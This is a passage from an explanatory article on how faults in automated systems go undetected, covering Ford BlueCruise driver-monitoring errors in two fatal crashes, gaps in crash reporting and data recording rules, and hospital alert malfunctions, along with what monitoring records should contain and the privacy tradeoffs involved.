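In every car with the same version of Ford's BlueCruise, a brief glance at the road reset the countdown to a warning. But drivers wrongly rated as attentive had no alert to complain about, and Ford was slow to learn even of the fatal crashes.

According to the NTSB, Ford found out about the San Antonio crash 13 days later, when its staff saw a post by the driver on an online forum. By then the Philadelphia crash had already happened. Ford learned of that crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

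Both cars could send data to Ford wirelessly through programs designed to evaluate BlueCruise rather than report crashes, and this data did not include whether the airbags had deployed. The Philadelphia car also placed an automatic emergency call, but the data sent with the call did not include whether BlueCruise was on. The San Antonio car made no such call, probably because the feature is off until the driver enables it.

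Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag, if partial automation was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies can report only the crashes they know about. By December 2025, Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, while Ford had submitted 35. Tesla learned of 83% of its cases through telematics, the wireless data from cars. Ford listed telematics as the source for two, and according to the description of one of those, the driver reported the crash.

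Differences in the systems and in how many cars have them may explain some of this gap. But the NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. Suppose one company's cars have 100 reportable crashes and the company learns of about 90, while another company's cars have 200 and that company learns of about 10. In the database, the second company would look nine times as safe as the first.

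### What the cars recorded

The module that stores most of BlueCruise's data recorded nothing of the San Antonio crash, so investigators had no pictures of the road ahead and no record of the sensors' confidence levels for the Honda. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but its hazard lights were flashing afterward, and the NTSB could not establish why the data was missing.

In Philadelphia the same module worked, but Ford had designed it to save only the last two seconds of data before a crash. That was too little to show whether the car that swerved around the stopped vehicles had blocked the Ford driver's view, and therefore how much time an attentive driver would have had to react.

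Most of what investigators learned came from data that Ford had recorded voluntarily. No US rule requires cars to record whether partial automation was on or what it was doing. Investigators also needed Ford's help, including a special tool from the supplier of the monitoring system, to read the data. Without that help, neither they nor the police could have confirmed that BlueCruise was in use.

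In December 2024, NHTSA extended the required recording time from 5 to 20 seconds but did not add any data about automation. It had planned to consider requiring such data but dropped the plan in 2025.

The European Union requires cars to record more. According to the NTSB, all new passenger cars there have had to record the state of every safety and accident-avoidance system for the 30 seconds before a crash since July 2024. The rule doesn't name partial automation, but it covers the cruise control and automatic steering that make it up. If the recorder covers driver monitoring, 30 seconds of data would include all three alerts to look at the road that the two Fords gave before the crashes. The NTSB knows about those alerts only because both cars happened to be in a limited, randomly chosen group that sent such data to Ford.

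In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require that cars with partial automation notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes. It also asked for a minimum set of recorded data, covering whether the system was available and in use, when it blocked activation, what alerts it gave, and any faults.

That minimum would not have exposed the error in Philadelphia, because the monitoring system gave no alert in the last five seconds and had no known fault. The system's recorded judgment of the driver and the picture from its camera revealed the problem. A useful rule would also require cars to record the system's judgment and some of the evidence behind it.

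### Warnings that stopped appearing

A fault in hospital software can affect every doctor who uses it, and some have lasted for years. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four such faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

| Alert | Estimated error | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug | 9,774 alerts missing | More than 3 years | By chance, during a demonstration |
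| Lead test for two-year-olds | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days | Researchers graphed the number of alerts |
| Many different alerts, after a software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Users reported it immediately |
| Drugs such as aspirin for heart patients | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Users reported it almost immediately |

(The same alert can appear several times for one patient, so fewer patients were affected than these numbers suggest.)

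The two faults that removed alerts lasted far longer than the two that added them. After the upgrade, the software suggested a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, which any doctor would recognize as a mistake. A missing alert has the same effect as predicting that the doctor will remember the test without help, and a doctor who has forgotten the test has no reason to notice the missing reminder.

The amiodarone fault also took effect gradually. Somebody changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, but the rule still looked for 40. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients were not due for a reminder until they had taken the drug for a year. The number of alerts therefore stayed the same for a year and then slowly fell.

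The lead alert stopped because someone, apparently by accident, had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status without filling in which answers should count, so no child could meet them. The staff's manual log had no entry for the change, and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 physicians in charge of hospital information systems. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction. Twenty-four said they had learned of malfunctions from users, while only six had found any in performance reports. The sample was small and not representative, but other research also suggests that relying on users to report faults leaves some undiscovered.

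### How to find a missing warning

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, charted five years of activity for 226 alerts at a hospital in Oregon. They confirmed four malfunctions, none of which users or analysts had noticed. One alert was supposed to stop patients from leaving without a flu vaccine that a doctor had ordered. Staff switched it off after each flu season and twice forgot to switch it back on.

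Four malfunctions in 8,300 months of alert activity works out to about one a year for a hospital with 200 alerts. The real rate may be higher, because the researchers found nine other odd patterns they could not explain.

Checking hundreds of charts by eye takes a lot of work, so the researchers also tried automatic statistical tests. The tests caught 18 of the 19 patterns an expert had marked as odd, but they also flagged 44 alerts the expert considered normal. Most of the alerts a hospital investigated using these tests would be false alarms, although some of those 44 could have been faults the expert missed.

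Clinicians' comments can reveal the opposite kind of fault. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions, three of which were discovered through comments that users left when they overrode an alert. One alert asked doctors to monitor drug levels in patients taking cyclosporine, which is unnecessary when the drug is given as eye drops. One user wrote "cyclosporine is eye drops!", an explanation that would have been lost if the system had recorded only the override.

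Users can't comment on an alert that never appears. Another of the nine alerts was supposed to suggest treatment to smokers who weren't receiving any. It didn't appear for those who used a nasal spray for dry eyes, because the spray contains a drug that also helps people quit smoking. One of the researchers found the error after seeing a Facebook ad for the spray.

An alert can also start to fail when nobody has changed it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Mayo Clinic screened about 1,500 alerts by how often staff overrode them. Overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023, but technical staff found no error in its logic. One factor was that the clinic had just stopped requiring masks everywhere, so the same rule now applied to different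 behavior.

When one hospital finds a fault in its alerts, others can look for the same fault without waiting for a patient to miss treatment. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns of malfunction across organizations and record systems. For example, alerts at several organizations failed to suggest heart drugs called beta-blockers for patients who were using one only as eye drops.

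### What a record has to contain

To find a mistaken prediction about people, a developer needs to know what the system predicted, what it did, how the person responded and what eventually happened. OpenAI had its model's replies and users' clicks, but those did not show whether the advice had helped. Ford's cars recorded that the drivers were attentive and did not brake, but Ford did not learn the outcome for weeks.

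The record of actions should include decisions to do nothing. The hospital in Boston counted the alerts that appeared, but a list of the children the lead rule had checked without producing an alert would have shown within days that it was producing none at all. The record should also include the software version, so that investigators can tell which change introduced a fault.

Crash records alone are not enough either. Suppose a monitoring system rated 90 of 100 drivers as attentive just before they crashed. If it also rates drivers as attentive 90% of the time on ordinary trips, its ratings are unrelated to crash risk. If it rates them as attentive 99% of the time on ordinary trips, "inattentive" ratings are ten times as common before crashes, so the ratings are useful even though the system missed most of the drivers who crashed. Only a sample of ordinary trips can distinguish the two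 cases.

### The privacy objection

Such records can be very intrusive. They could include pictures of drivers' faces, conversations about a user's marriage, or a list of every warning a doctor ignored. People may reasonably fear that an employer, an insurer or the police will use the records against them. That fear could also change the behavior being recorded. For example, doctors might start accepting warnings they think are wrong to look careful.

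Some errors can be found with very little personal information. Daily totals without patients' names were enough to show that the lead alert had stopped. Ford's monitoring module saves its data only after a trigger such as a crash or sudden braking. This keeps most driving private but leaves out the ordinary trips needed for comparison.

Reviewers can find errors shared by many users by checking a random sample much smaller than the number of users. If an error affects 1% of people and a reviewer can recognize it, 300 randomly chosen records have a 95% chance of including at least one case, whether the service has 10,000 users or 500 million. If an error affects one person in 10,000, reviewers would need about 30,000 records for the same chance.

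Letting people refuse to share their data protects them but can bias the sample. Ford requires drivers to agree to share data when they first activate BlueCruise, but owners can opt out later and keep using it. If drivers who hold phones in front of the windshield are the most likely to opt out, the remaining data will make the driver monitoring look better than it is.
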